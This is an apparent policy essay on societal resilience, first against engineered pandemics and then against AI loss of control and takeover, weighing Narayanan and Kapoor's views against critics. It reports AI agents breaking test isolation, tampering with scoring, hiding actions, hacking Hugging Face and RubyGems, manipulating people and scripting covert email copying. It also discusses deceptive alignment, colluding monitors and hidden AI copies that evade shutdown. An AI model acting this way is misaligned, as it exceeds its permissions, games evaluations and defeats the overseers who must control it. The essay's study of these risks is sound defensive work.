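Testing sewage can detect an outbreak sooner, because people infected with many kinds of virus shed them whether or not they feel ill. In 2022, British scientists repeatedly found poliovirus in London's sewage, and health officials offered children an extra vaccine dose before doctors had seen any cases of paralysis. This was a success, but the scientists knew which virus to look for and already had a vaccine.

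To detect a new pathogen, laboratories would have to read all the genetic material in a sewage sample and look for something unusual that was becoming more common. This doesn't require knowing in advance what an attacker will use, but it is difficult early in an outbreak, when the new virus makes up a tiny part of the material in the sewage. A city might need to process a great deal of material every week to find the virus in time.

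### Masks and clean air

Unlike vaccines, protective equipment and air-cleaning systems work against almost any airborne pathogen, so a government can buy them before it knows what the disease is.

How much masks help depends on whether people wear them. In a randomised trial in 600 Bangladeshi villages during the COVID-19 pandemic, free masks and a campaign to promote them raised the proportion of people wearing masks properly from 13% to 42%. Confirmed infections with symptoms fell by about 9%. The effect would probably have been larger if everyone had worn a mask, and an N95 respirator, which filters at least 95% of very small particles, protects better than a simple mask. Still, the trial is a reason not to assume that protective equipment will work as well in everyday use as it does in a laboratory.

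Cleaning indoor air requires less effort from the people it protects. Ventilation and filters remove germs from a room, and certain ultraviolet lamps inactivate them. In a room-sized test chamber at the University of Leeds, lamps using far-UVC, a type of ultraviolet light, reduced live bacteria in the air by 98%. The test did not measure infections in people. The lamps also would not prevent infections in buildings without them, so the benefit to a city depends on how many homes, schools and workplaces have clean air.

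### Waiting for a vaccine

Vaccines can protect people far more completely. The first one authorised against COVID-19 prevented about 95% of symptomatic illness in its main trial, although protection against infection fell later as the virus changed. Testing and manufacturing took more time than design. Another company's vaccine went into its first volunteer in March 2020, about nine weeks after scientists published the virus's genome, but a year after the first authorisation only about half of the world's people had completed a first course.

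An international effort, the 100 Days Mission, aims to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. Researchers hope to do this by preparing vaccines for whole families of viruses, so that in an emergency they only need to adapt an existing one. This would be far faster than the 11 months it took to develop a COVID-19 vaccine, but it may not be possible for a virus unlike any they have studied. Other viruses may resist vaccines altogether, as HIV has. More than 40 million people have died of AIDS-related illnesses. Drugs eventually made HIV manageable for people who could get them, and researchers had time to develop them partly because the virus kills slowly.

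### What has to happen in the first hundred days

Even 100 days is a long time in a fast epidemic. Suppose 10,000 people are infected when doctors discover a new disease, and the number doubles every five days. After 100 days it will have doubled 20 times, reaching about 10.5 billion, more than the world's population. A real epidemic would slow down before then as it ran out of people to infect and frightened people stayed at home. But at that growth rate, almost everyone who could catch the disease would have been exposed before the vaccine arrived.

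If the doubling time rose to 20 days, the number would double only five times and reach 320,000. The next table shows how much difference this makes, assuming that without intervention each infected person infects two others after five days.

| Doubling time | Reduction in spread needed | Infected at one time after 100 days | Infected at one time after 11 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | None | More than the world's population | More than the world's population |
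| 10 days | 29% | About 10 million | More than the world's population |
| 20 days | 41% | 320,000 | About 930 million |
| 40 days | 45% | About 57,000 | About 3 million |

A doubling time of 20 days would probably be long enough if the vaccine took 100 days, but disastrous if it took 11 months. The last few percentage points of reduction in spread, just before the disease starts to shrink, are the most valuable. If each infected person would otherwise infect two others, a 41% reduction leaves the disease growing, but a reduction of more than 50% makes it shrink because each person then infects fewer than one other. If each would otherwise infect four others, the reduction would have to exceed 75%.

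Finding the outbreak sooner helps only if people act on it. If doctors discovered it 15 days earlier, when 1,250 people were infected, and nobody changed their behaviour, the epidemic would still grow on the same schedule. If people acted at once and lengthened the doubling time to 20 days, 40,000 people would be infected 100 days later, instead of 320,000.

No single measure is likely to contain an outbreak, but several together could. Suppose that respirators and cleaner air each reduce the spread by 20%, and testing and isolation reduce it by 25%. If these effects are independent, the spread falls to 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.75, or 48% of its original level, and the outbreak slowly shrinks. If the respirators then run out, the spread rises to 60% of its original level, and infections double about every 19 days. A society that relied on all three measures would therefore need enough respirators to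 last until a vaccine arrived.

Resilience would also require people to keep the water, electricity and food supply running. They can't do that from home, and in an outbreak of a very deadly disease they might refuse to come to work without protection they trusted. If essential services failed, people would have to go out looking for food and water, which would spread the disease further. So the best respirators should probably go to these workers as well as to hospital staff.

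New Zealand's response to COVID-19 is evidence that a society can hold out for this long. In 2020 it closed its borders, kept people at home and went 102 days without a known case of local transmission. Most of its people were vaccinated before they encountered the virus. Being an island country with a few weeks' warning helped, but the measures were still expensive and hard on people. An attacker could also release a disease in several places at once, which would make closing a border much less useful.

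Until a vaccine exists, resilience measures have to keep the number of people each infected person infects, on average, below one or very close to it for three months to a year. The biology proposals in Narayanan and Kapoor's 2026 essay all act before an attacker has a weapon, while their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute adds early warning systems. Those are worth having, but a government that expects one attack to get through also needs stockpiled respirators, clean air in public buildings, and vaccine trials and factories that can start at short notice. With all of this in place, it could plausibly absorb a pandemic somewhat worse than COVID-19. Relying on resilience would be much less safe against a disease that spread widely before causing symptoms and also resisted vaccines.

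### Mirror life

The scientists who know most about mirror bacteria do not want anyone to rely on resilience against them. Many of the molecules of life could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, but living things build their proteins and DNA from only one. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Nobody has made one. In *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life*, published in *Science*, Adamala and colleagues (2024) warned that such a bacterium might escape many of the immune defences of people, animals and plants, which recognise microbes partly by the shape of their molecules. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not affect it either.

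The 38 authors, some of whom had been working towards mirror cells, concluded that nobody should create mirror bacteria, even ones designed not to survive outside a laboratory, unless strong new evidence shows that they are safe. Respirators and new antibiotics might protect some people, but no government could treat every forest and farm. An organism that established itself in the soil and the sea would also be there permanently, so people could not just shelter from it until a vaccine arrived.

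Narayanan and Kapoor's usual objections to restrictions are weaker against a ban on making mirror bacteria. Such a ban would remove no existing product, and Adamala and colleagues did not call for ending research on individual mirror molecules, some of which may be useful as medicines. They thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away and would require large advances. That gives governments and research funders time to agree on a ban while very few laboratories could attempt the work, although faster progress in biology would shorten that time.

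## Can resilience stop or reverse a takeover by misaligned AI?

In a takeover, misaligned AI systems gain decisive power that people cannot take back. This has never happened. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can prevent it mostly with defences they need anyway. Their critics think those defences would fail against an AI much more capable than the people relying on them.

### The normal-technology answer

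In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor describe two steps that lead to a loss of control: AI systems become capable enough to acquire a great deal of power, and then they use it against people's interests. People who expect superintelligence tend to think nobody could keep a superintelligent system from gaining power, so they concentrate on alignment, giving the system goals that match what people want. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely, but they concentrate on preventing AI systems from gaining that power.

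Hardening helps stop a takeover, because a misaligned AI trying to seize a power grid would have to get past the same login checks and separated networks as a human criminal. Narayanan and Kapoor also rely on organisations trying AI systems on minor work first. In a famous thought experiment, an AI with the goal of making paperclips takes over the world's resources to make more of them. Narayanan and Kapoor consider a simpler machine, a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it took the order too literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it. They conclude that organisations would never let a system with so little common sense run a factory.

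Gradual testing works well against an AI that fails openly, but much less well against deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves as intended during testing and causes harm once it has enough power. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception "a mere engineering problem", though an important one, and think defenders have several advantages: developers can examine the inside of a system, AI can help them detect deception, and a system that fools its developers still faces all the defences outside the company. They admit that the value of looking inside depends on how developers design a system and how much they invest in understanding it. Their confidence in gradual testing therefore depends on their confidence in detecting deception. If detection falls behind AI's ability to deceive, a good record in minor jobs is weak evidence of how a system will behave in a major one.

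Many of the controls Narayanan and Kapoor recommend are ordinary engineering, such as giving a system access only to the files and tools its task requires, installing automatic cut-offs, and using simpler, more reliable AI to monitor a more capable one. They are less confident in having a person approve every action, because this removes most of the benefit of automation and people end up approving everything. They expect businesses to adopt good controls mainly out of self-interest, since poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be worth using.

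*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project (the group that wrote the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*), objects that the boldest users set the pace of adoption. After an untested update, the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and posted violent abuse on the social network X for hours. Its owners briefly took it offline, and when it returned, millions of people went on asking it factual questions. The group thinks the users who matter most are AI companies, governments and armed forces. The 2025 essay it was answering explicitly leaves out military AI, so that essay's argument about careful adoption doesn't cover armed forces.

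### When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

The first serious test of these ideas came in July 2026, when OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of AI agents, which are models that take many steps towards a goal with little human help. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone in an isolated test environment. Some tasks were effectively impossible to complete as intended. According to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*, the agents found a way to communicate, divided up the work and shared their discoveries. Some tried to interfere with the scoring or hide part of what they were doing. They also got onto the internet, and many attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

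OpenAI called in two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. METR reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The attack's main aim seems to have been to find out how the test was scored. Nobody had told the agents to attack another company. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, said the model knew that it shouldn't attack Hugging Face and that it was breaking the rules, according to enikos.gr's *Η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη αρχίζει να ξεφεύγει από τον ανθρώπινο έλεγχο*, a Greek account of a New York Times article. OpenAI's technical report called the attack an unintended by-product of the agents' attempts to solve the tests.

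The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity on its own side until 19 July, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. The next day, OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them. The agents depended on OpenAI's computers, which presumably made them much easier to stop. But Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, says they had taken control of a large part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure.

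Other cases emerged over the following months. OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, a service that distributes software components, and tried to upload malicious software. Another group had used an abandoned German-language wiki to communicate despite restrictions. These agents had been on the internet since May, but an outside research team made the case public, after the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) also describes a Claude agent that tried to manipulate people during a cyber test AISI had permitted. The institute placed three of the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents at the same level on its scale of loss-of-control risk, and asked whether the leading laboratories had all crossed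 the same capability threshold.

In November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written, but never run, scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. OpenAI suspected that the behaviour came from a safety measure, training meant to help models resist malicious instructions hidden in text.

Judging by the damage, society absorbed all of this easily. In the Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, two environmental policy writers who claim no special expertise in AI find little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. In their experience, new risks usually resemble old ones, and remedies are more readily available than either side admits. They also say that software can do terrible damage without being self-aware. This matters more for resilience, because Hugging Face had to deal with the same break-in whatever was going on inside the agents.

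The delay in detecting the attack is more worrying. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity eight days after its agents first got into Hugging Face. If an escaped system started on one computer and doubled the number it controlled every day, it would control 256 after eight days and about a billion after 30. No real system has spread like that, and few computers could run a large model, but a delay that did little harm in July could be disastrous if a later system spread quickly.

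The known incidents are also a biased sample, because they exclude any that nobody discovered. Sydney Von Arx, one of the researchers who reported the wiki case, thinks there may have been others like it. Even a complete list would cover only today's agents, and a more capable system might behave differently.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor changed their minds about

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) responded on 14 September with an essay, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, in which they look for a position between those of AI safety researchers and cybersecurity professionals. The safety researchers mostly see the incidents as alignment failures and expect worse ones as agents learn to reason covertly. The security professionals mostly blame AI companies for neglecting basic precautions.

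Kapoor and Narayanan agree that OpenAI's precautions were inadequate, and think known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. But they don't think 30-year-old security methods will be enough for future agents. They call the control of AI agents an unsolved problem and are cautiously optimistic that the right investment would let control keep up with capabilities. They expect extra money to achieve more in control than in alignment. They say companies need better methods, usable tools based on existing research, and internal rules that make staff use them. They also want the law to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do.

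They admit that their 2025 essay paid too little attention to dangers that arise while a company is still developing and testing a model, and that they were too confident companies would take basic precautions. They also underestimated how uneven AI progress would be, and so how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as hacking.

These are significant concessions, because the 2025 argument relied on organisations giving AI systems power only after the systems had proved reliable. OpenAI's agents gained access to Hugging Face without authorisation during a test, before the gradual process of earning trust had begun. A hospital that refuses to use unreliable AI is still exposed to agents that escape from someone else's laboratory.

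The new essay therefore gives more weight to controls at the source. These controls fit its general approach because they don't limit who can obtain powerful AI, as nonproliferation would. But they depend on the developer and don't strengthen the targets, so a government that invested only in hospitals and power grids would miss much of what the essay recommends.

They have not become much more worried about a takeover. They think safety researchers treat rogue agents as inherently catastrophic because the researchers assume an endless list of dangers will follow. They would rather identify particular dangers and defend against each one. They consider cyberattacks urgent because agents can carry them out on their own, and they now think advances in AI agents could plausibly upset the balance between cyber attackers and defenders. They also want defences against biological risks and the risks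 of military AI.

They also think the incidents support their "continuity hypothesis". Misbehaviour became obvious while agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at covering their tracks, and the public reaction was fierce. If this pattern continues, people can learn from small failures before they face a large one. But developers make the next model safer only when they fix the reasons an agent misbehaves, and if they just train away the visible signs, they may end up with a model that hides its misbehaviour better.

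### An argument that the defences would fail

The incidents so far involved agents that people could still stop. Critics can argue that resilience would fail against a much more capable system:

1. A capable misaligned AI changes its plans in response to the defences it meets.
2. It may gain decisive power before anyone notices.
3. The AI systems that people rely on for defence may share its flaw.
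4. After a successful takeover, nobody is left who can respond.
5. People therefore cannot rely on resilience to stop a takeover, and resilience cannot reverse one.

The claim that nobody could respond after a takeover is true by definition, since a takeover that people could undo would only be a very damaging loss of control. So resilience can't reverse a takeover. People disagree about whether it can stop one, and the answer depends on the first three premises.

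The July agents already adapted to defences in a limited way when they found routes around the barriers between them. The AI Futures Project expects far more capable successors. It thinks AI will begin to improve itself within two to ten years, eventually producing models to which today's estimates of AI's limits no longer apply. It agrees that control is valuable while AI is close to human level. In its scenario, even a mediocre control system helps humanity survive by giving it more time. It also accepts that control might work indefinitely if AI never advanced much further.

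The group argues that everyday cybersecurity relies on assumptions that a superintelligent opponent would break. Attackers normally spend far less than a state would on any one target, and they can't rewrite the law that protects their victims. The group illustrates the difference with a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides attackers into the Israeli intelligence agency Mossad and everyone else. A good password is usually enough against everyone else, but nothing an ordinary person does will stop Mossad. The group would rather use alignment to make sure that a superintelligent AI has no wish to harm people.

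Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that people will face such an opponent, because they expect AI to be no more capable, in any useful sense, than people using AI. They think trained people are already close to the limit of what anyone could do in forecasting elections or persuading people to act against their own interests. The AI Futures Project sees no reason for the limit to be at the human level, since exceptional people and better methods keep surpassing earlier records. No existing system can settle this, but the September essay slightly weakens the normal-technology side's case because its authors had already underestimated how fast AI would improve at hacking.

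A different reply accepts that AI may become superintelligent but holds that defence is still not hopeless. Even a superintelligence needs electricity and cannot break the laws of physics or mathematics. Some researchers at RAND think engineers can use these limits to protect critical infrastructure. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that hardening that could stop a superintelligence would also stop a state or company from using an obedient one to seize power, a danger that alignment alone does not remove.

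A misaligned AI might take over before anyone notices. Suppose a takeover requires 20 steps and defenders have an independent 20% chance of noticing each one. The AI would then complete all 20 unnoticed about 1% of the time. If the chance of noticing each step fell to 2%, it would succeed unnoticed about 67% of the time.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to improve the detection of deception as well as deception itself, so they have some reason to hope that deception will usually be noticed. The July incident is mixed evidence. The agents left enough traces for investigators to reconstruct their actions, but OpenAI took days to notice hundreds of them attacking another company. Better monitoring would probably have caught them much sooner. It is less clear that it would catch a system that understood the monitoring and waited to act until it could finish before anyone reacted.

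A company can assume that its email filter isn't secretly helping spammers, but it can't be as sure that an AI system isn't helping another AI system it is meant to monitor. If both come from the same model, or from similar training, they may share the same flaw, and the monitor may overlook the other's misbehaviour or even cooperate with it. The AI Futures Project compares this with espionage, where an agency with excellent computer security still has to worry that some of its staff are working for the enemy.

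The evidence is thin. OpenAI's agents cooperated without being told to, but they were doing the same kind of task and were not monitoring each other. Their cooperation shows that nominally separate systems may not be independent, which is a weaker claim than the premise. Defenders can also reduce the danger by using monitors from several developers, which is an argument for the competition that Narayanan and Kapoor want. Their proposal to have simpler systems monitor more capable ones would also help, provided the simpler systems can understand what the more capable ones are doing.

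Toner leaves takeover out of her argument for adaptation buffers. She reasons that people have long experience coping with new technologies that give criminals powerful tools, but no experience with machines that are smarter and more capable than humans.

The buffer itself may also disappear. In a takeover, the leading model that would normally give defenders their warning could itself be the attacker.

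Some people who reject the normal-technology thesis still want the policy. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong to the 2025 essay, says it is deeply wrong to think that controlling AI needs no technical breakthrough. But it says the essay's policy conclusions may be right for a different reason: the West can't risk slowing its defences while its adversaries get better at attacking. That is a reason to build defences, but it doesn't make them more likely to work against a takeover.

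### Planning for an AI that people no longer control

If prevention fails, the outcome may depend on how far an incident can spread and whether people can bear the consequences of stopping it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, May 2026) proposes two kinds of resilience for this situation. It defines loss of control more narrowly than most of the debate does, including only cases in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

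One kind of resilience aims to keep it possible for humans to regain control. Defenders could do this without outsmarting a superintelligence if they built systems it could not get around. For example, manufacturers could build robots that stop working unless they regularly receive encrypted permission from equipment under human control. The robot's hardware would enforce the rule, so an AI could not remove it by rewriting software. Large power stations could keep physical off switches that no hacker could bypass, and restarting a station could require two people to identify themselves in person.

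Such measures leave an AI with less certain options, such as persuading someone to help it. This helps even if persuasion sometimes works, because each person the AI approaches might report it. But if the permission system for robots made every robot depend on one authority, anyone who took over that authority could control all the robots or turn them all off. Several independent authorities would be safer, but harder to run.

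The other kind of resilience helps society survive its own emergency response. Stopping a widely distributed AI might mean cutting off the networks and electricity that hospitals, water companies and food suppliers also depend on. A government that knows millions of people would go hungry may wait too long to act. Stored food and medicine, backup power and plans for keeping a government running would make it easier to act in time.

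Gruetzemacher divides responses into three classes of increasing severity. Each class has different measures for an AI that resists control and for accidents, such as many AI systems interacting too fast for people to follow.

| Class | If the AI resists | If it is an accident |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems | Automatic kill switches, required human checks |
| 1 | Breaking up networks, shutting down computing centres | Emergency shutdowns ordered by regulators |
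| 2 | Shutting down power and industrial production | Coordinated shutdowns in several countries |

Gruetzemacher recommends guarding against accidents with circuit breakers like those in stock markets and nuclear reactors. They act automatically and are easy to reset once people have found the fault. If a circuit breaker fails, it should leave the system disconnected. If an AI resists, officials would move up through the classes, keeping each measure in place until they confirmed the threat was gone. They would shut down power only to avoid something even worse, because a shutdown would probably affect the medical care, food and water of billions of people.

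Ending a shutdown could also be dangerous. An AI might have hidden copies of itself on people's phones and computers, and a program that monitored the news for signs that life was returning to normal. When officials reconnected the networks, the program would restart the AI with information about how its first attempt had failed. The safest response would be to replace much of the equipment or leave it disconnected indefinitely. Gruetzemacher doubts anyone would choose this unless the AI had already done enormous damage.

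Gruetzemacher also argues that preparation could deter an AI from attempting a takeover, because success would be less certain. This argument seems much more speculative than the rest of the paper. He recognises that an AI that expected its developer to replace it soon might take the risk anyway.

The plan's greater weakness is that it starts only once people know there is a problem. Gruetzemacher deliberately leaves out detecting an incident and confirming what it is, so his framework does not address the objection that an AI might act before anyone notices. Officials also need to act quickly against an AI that is spreading, yet be almost certain before cutting a country's power. Automatic circuit breakers would save time in smaller incidents, but a false alarm that caused a national blackout could itself be a catastrophe.

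Planning of this kind has only just begun. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND ran four times. Participants played senior US national security officials and had to recommend a response to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. If the people who would hold those jobs in a real emergency took part, exercises like this could show them which decisions they would struggle to make in time.

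### Options of last resort

In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers three options that the United States might be able to carry out alone and at short notice if a hostile AI had already spread around the world.

The most violent option would be to explode nuclear weapons at high altitude, where each would send out an electromagnetic pulse that could destroy electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the mainland United States with a strong pulse. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150, since each pulse is strong enough over only about 100,000 square kilometres.

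Nobody knows how much damage the electromagnetic pulse from these nuclear explosions would do. A windowless building with metal walls weakens the pulse about tenfold, and data centres may have similar protection. The weapons might therefore ruin the electricity grid people depend on and leave many of the AI's computers working. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of a war and fire back. Vermeer thinks the option makes sense only if the AI threatens the survival of the government or of humanity, and if the pulse would hurt the AI more than it hurt the people fighting it.

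Shutting down the whole internet would be less destructive but very difficult, because its designers built it to keep working when parts of it fail. A shutdown would also disrupt services that people would need to survive the crisis.

The last option is to release other AI programs against the rogue one. Some would hunt it down, while "digital vermin" would multiply and use up the computing resources it needed. These programs are hypothetical, and people might lose control of them too. Gruetzemacher adds that an AI hunter would probably need almost as much freedom as the AI it was hunting.

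Vermeer considers only an AI that has already spread around the world. He concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably against it, that countries should plan together before a crisis, and that preventing this situation is essential. He leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, which could still work against an AI that hasn't yet spread. Resilience against a takeover should therefore be used early, while the AI still depends on computers that people can find and turn off.

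### Losing control without a single event

People might also lose control slowly, with no attack to notice. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) describes a range from sudden breakout to gradual disempowerment. Jan Kulveit and co-authors used "gradual disempowerment" in 2025 to mean a slow decline in human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and government. Governments and companies have had to take some notice of what people want because they have depended on people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI did most of that work, they would lose one of their main reasons to listen to people.

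This could happen without any AI deceiving anyone or seeking power. A hospital might let AI schedule its operations and order its medicines, then stop training staff to do these jobs. Each decision could save money and improve care. Ten years later, the hospital might still have the legal right to turn the system off but no longer have anyone who could run the hospital without it.

Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk also involves a slow loss of resilience, but it ends when some crisis causes a collapse. Gradual disempowerment doesn't need a collapse, and people could lose the ability to change direction while the economy kept growing and services kept improving. The process would be harder to notice without the usual signs of trouble.

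Gruetzemacher calls it "slow capture" and classes it as an accidental loss of control, for which he generally recommends circuit breakers. A circuit breaker responds when something crosses a limit, but slow capture may involve no sudden change that would trigger one. Someone would have to choose a limit in advance, such as a maximum number of essential services that cannot run without AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor's programme offers some protection, since it includes strengthening democracy and labour markets. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they also predict that a growing share of human jobs will consist of directing and checking AI, mainly because the market will demand it. But the market could just as easily favour removing human checks. If one company saved money that way and nothing went wrong for years, its competitors would be under pressure to do the same.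 Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that people will constantly be tempted to let AI do larger tasks from start to finish, although they expect the risks to deter them.

A regulator could measure some of the lost capacity by requiring hospitals, banks and power companies to turn off their AI systems for a day each year and record which services they could still provide. If the list got shorter every year, the regulator would know that people were losing the ability to take back control, and could require these organizations to train staff while someone still knew how to do the work.

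## Can better evidence give warning before an irreversible harm?

Resilience can't reverse a takeover, and a vaccine might arrive too late for many of the people an engineered disease would kill. A government therefore needs to know whether such dangers are real while it can still act. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to make reducing uncertainty about AI a policy goal in its own right, and they think research could settle some of the most frightening questions. The answers would be useful only if they came before the harm.

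### What governments should try to find out

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor say that a compromise between people who expect superintelligence and people who don't is unlikely to work, because protecting against one future can make the other worse. Better evidence would help either way. They announce five approaches to getting it, although only four have their own headings:

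1. Governments should fund research on how AI causes harm in practice. Researchers know surprisingly little about how attackers actually use AI, and the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures, contains only what journalists chose to report.
2. They should also pay for reviews of existing evidence and for joint studies by researchers who disagree. The essay mentions these under research funding, and they are presumably the approach without a heading.
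3. They should monitor how people use AI and how it fails, with new regulation if necessary.
4. They should tell researchers which evidence would be useful. Some advisory bodies have done this by asking about "marginal risk", which in this case means how much danger an open-weight model adds compared with a closed one.
5. They should consider how any AI policy would affect the supply of evidence, as well as its benefits and risks.

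The need for evidence can be a reason either to release a model's weights or to withhold them. Narayanan and Kapoor note that outside researchers can study an open-weight model more thoroughly, but that it is easier to monitor how people use a closed one. The two choices are not equal when a harm is irreversible, because a company can release a closed model's weights later but can't recall them once they are public.

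### Is misalignment more like an asteroid or a war?

In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was already on a path that would either hit or miss, so the 2% reflected only the limits of their measurements, and further observations settled the question. If an analyst puts the risk of nuclear war in the next decade at 10%, much of the uncertainty is about events that haven't happened yet, so more observation would probably not remove it.

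Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk "speculative" if we don't know whether it is real but further research could settle the question, as when astronomers track an asteroid that might hit Earth. They consider catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative risk they discuss. The scenario in which an AI turns the world into paperclips depends on assumptions about how companies build AI and how organisations use it, and researchers can investigate whether those assumptions are true.

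The AI Futures Project accepts that AI risk is harder to forecast than nuclear risk but objects that the difference is only one of degree. Estimates of nuclear risk also vary widely. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%, and two groups of skilled forecasters once disagreed tenfold about the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war. Someone who knew the whole future would put each risk at either 0% or 100%, and a single fact, such as whether China's leader plans to invade Taiwan soon, could change the nuclear estimate a great deal.

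Misalignment seems to belong partly in each category. Researchers might be able to discover whether a finished model would deceive its developer in a certain situation, because that is a fact about the model. But whether some company will build a dangerous model in 2029 depends on decisions nobody has made yet, so research on today's models can settle only part of the risk.

The AI Futures Project also argues that setting speculative risks aside would be a mistake even if the distinction were sound. As an example, it cites a 3 March 2020 article in which the economist Tyler Cowen described two groups of people. One extrapolated the growth of COVID-19 and expected a disaster, while the other thought the worst outcomes unlikely, even if they couldn't say exactly why. The second group's way of thinking is usually reliable because most of the world changes slowly most of the time, but in this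 case it was wrong. The AI Futures Project says people should have acted on their best guess instead of treating their uncertainty as a reason to feel safe.

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restricting people's freedom because of speculative risks but, as the group admits, they never explicitly recommend ignoring those risks. The COVID example is therefore strongest as an argument about timing. Research did settle how dangerous the virus was, but people in many countries waited for that research while the virus spread.

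Research that can settle a risk also has to do so before the danger arrives. The asteroid YR4 was an easy case because astronomers knew the date of the possible impact seven years ahead, and observing the asteroid didn't change its path. With AI, nobody knows when a model might become capable of a takeover, and companies keep replacing the models that researchers study.

### The dispute over probabilities

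In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue against acting on such probabilities, as a government might if it can't wait for certainty. They describe three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic, and think all three fail for existential risk from AI.

Forecasters can't extrapolate from similar events, as car insurers do, because nothing similar enough to an AI catastrophe has happened. Some attempts use animal extinctions or the Industrial Revolution, which reveal little about whether people could lose control of a superintelligent AI. Astronomers can estimate how often huge asteroids strike because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. No one has a comparably reliable model of AI development and governance, so forecasters have to rely on personal judgement.

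Experts disagree widely about how likely AI is to cause human extinction. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median AI expert put the chance by 2100 at 3%. A quarter of the AI experts said 0.25% or less, and a quarter said 12% or more. The median forecasting specialist said 0.38%. The participants had months to persuade each other, with money at stake, but few changed their minds.

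A forecaster's record on other questions doesn't help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%, and so greatly exaggerates very rare dangers. With a common scoring method, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster would score better.

The dispute became much more public in September 2026, when Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, said there was a more than 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, told the BBC's Newsnight that this estimate was "not unreasonable". Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* complains that hardly anyone asked where such claims came from. That is a fair complaint about a number with no published reasoning behind it.

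But people who refuse to give a number still have to make a judgement. The 2024 essay also claims that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, and a reader pointed out in the comments that uncertainty should apply to both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people who want to limit others' freedom carry the burden of proof. This is a reasonable principle of government, but it doesn't reduce the danger if there is one.

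Their objection to weighing probabilities against costs also doesn't apply to every risk. In an October 2026 essay, *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, they say they see nothing wrong with the method for biological risks, but they still reject it for existential risk from AI.

Governments could at least estimate how much a disaster would cost without agreeing on how likely it is. In *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster to Estimate Its Costs*, Carpenter (2026) points out that the US government has for years required insurers to estimate the cost of hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks.

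### When is it worth waiting?

Economists have studied a similar problem since the 1970s. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area when people might later learn that it was worth more untouched. People who preserve a valley this year can still flood it next year, but they can't undo the flooding. Preserving it therefore has a value that a simple comparison of average costs and benefits omits. Claude Henry reached a similar result in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* (1974).

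This favours keeping choices open, though it is sometimes taken as a general case for caution. Delaying the release of a model's weights keeps choices open, but delaying a safeguard while a dangerous capability spreads may remove them. Restrictions can also be difficult to reverse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may get stuck with measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed.

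Suppose, to use invented numbers, that there is a 5% chance that a disaster is coming. It would cost 1,000, and a measure costing 20 would certainly prevent it. Researchers have a probability *q* of finding out in time whether the danger is real.

A government that acts now pays 20. If it waits and gets the answer, it pays 20 only in the 5% of cases where the danger is real, which averages 1. If it waits and gets no answer, it does nothing and loses 50 on average. The average cost of waiting is therefore

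*q* × 1 + (1 − *q*) × 50 = 50 − 49*q*.

Waiting is better than acting now only if *q* is above about 0.61. If *q* is 0.9, the loss from waiting is 5.9, much lower than from acting now, but if *q* is 0.5, it is 25.5, which is higher.

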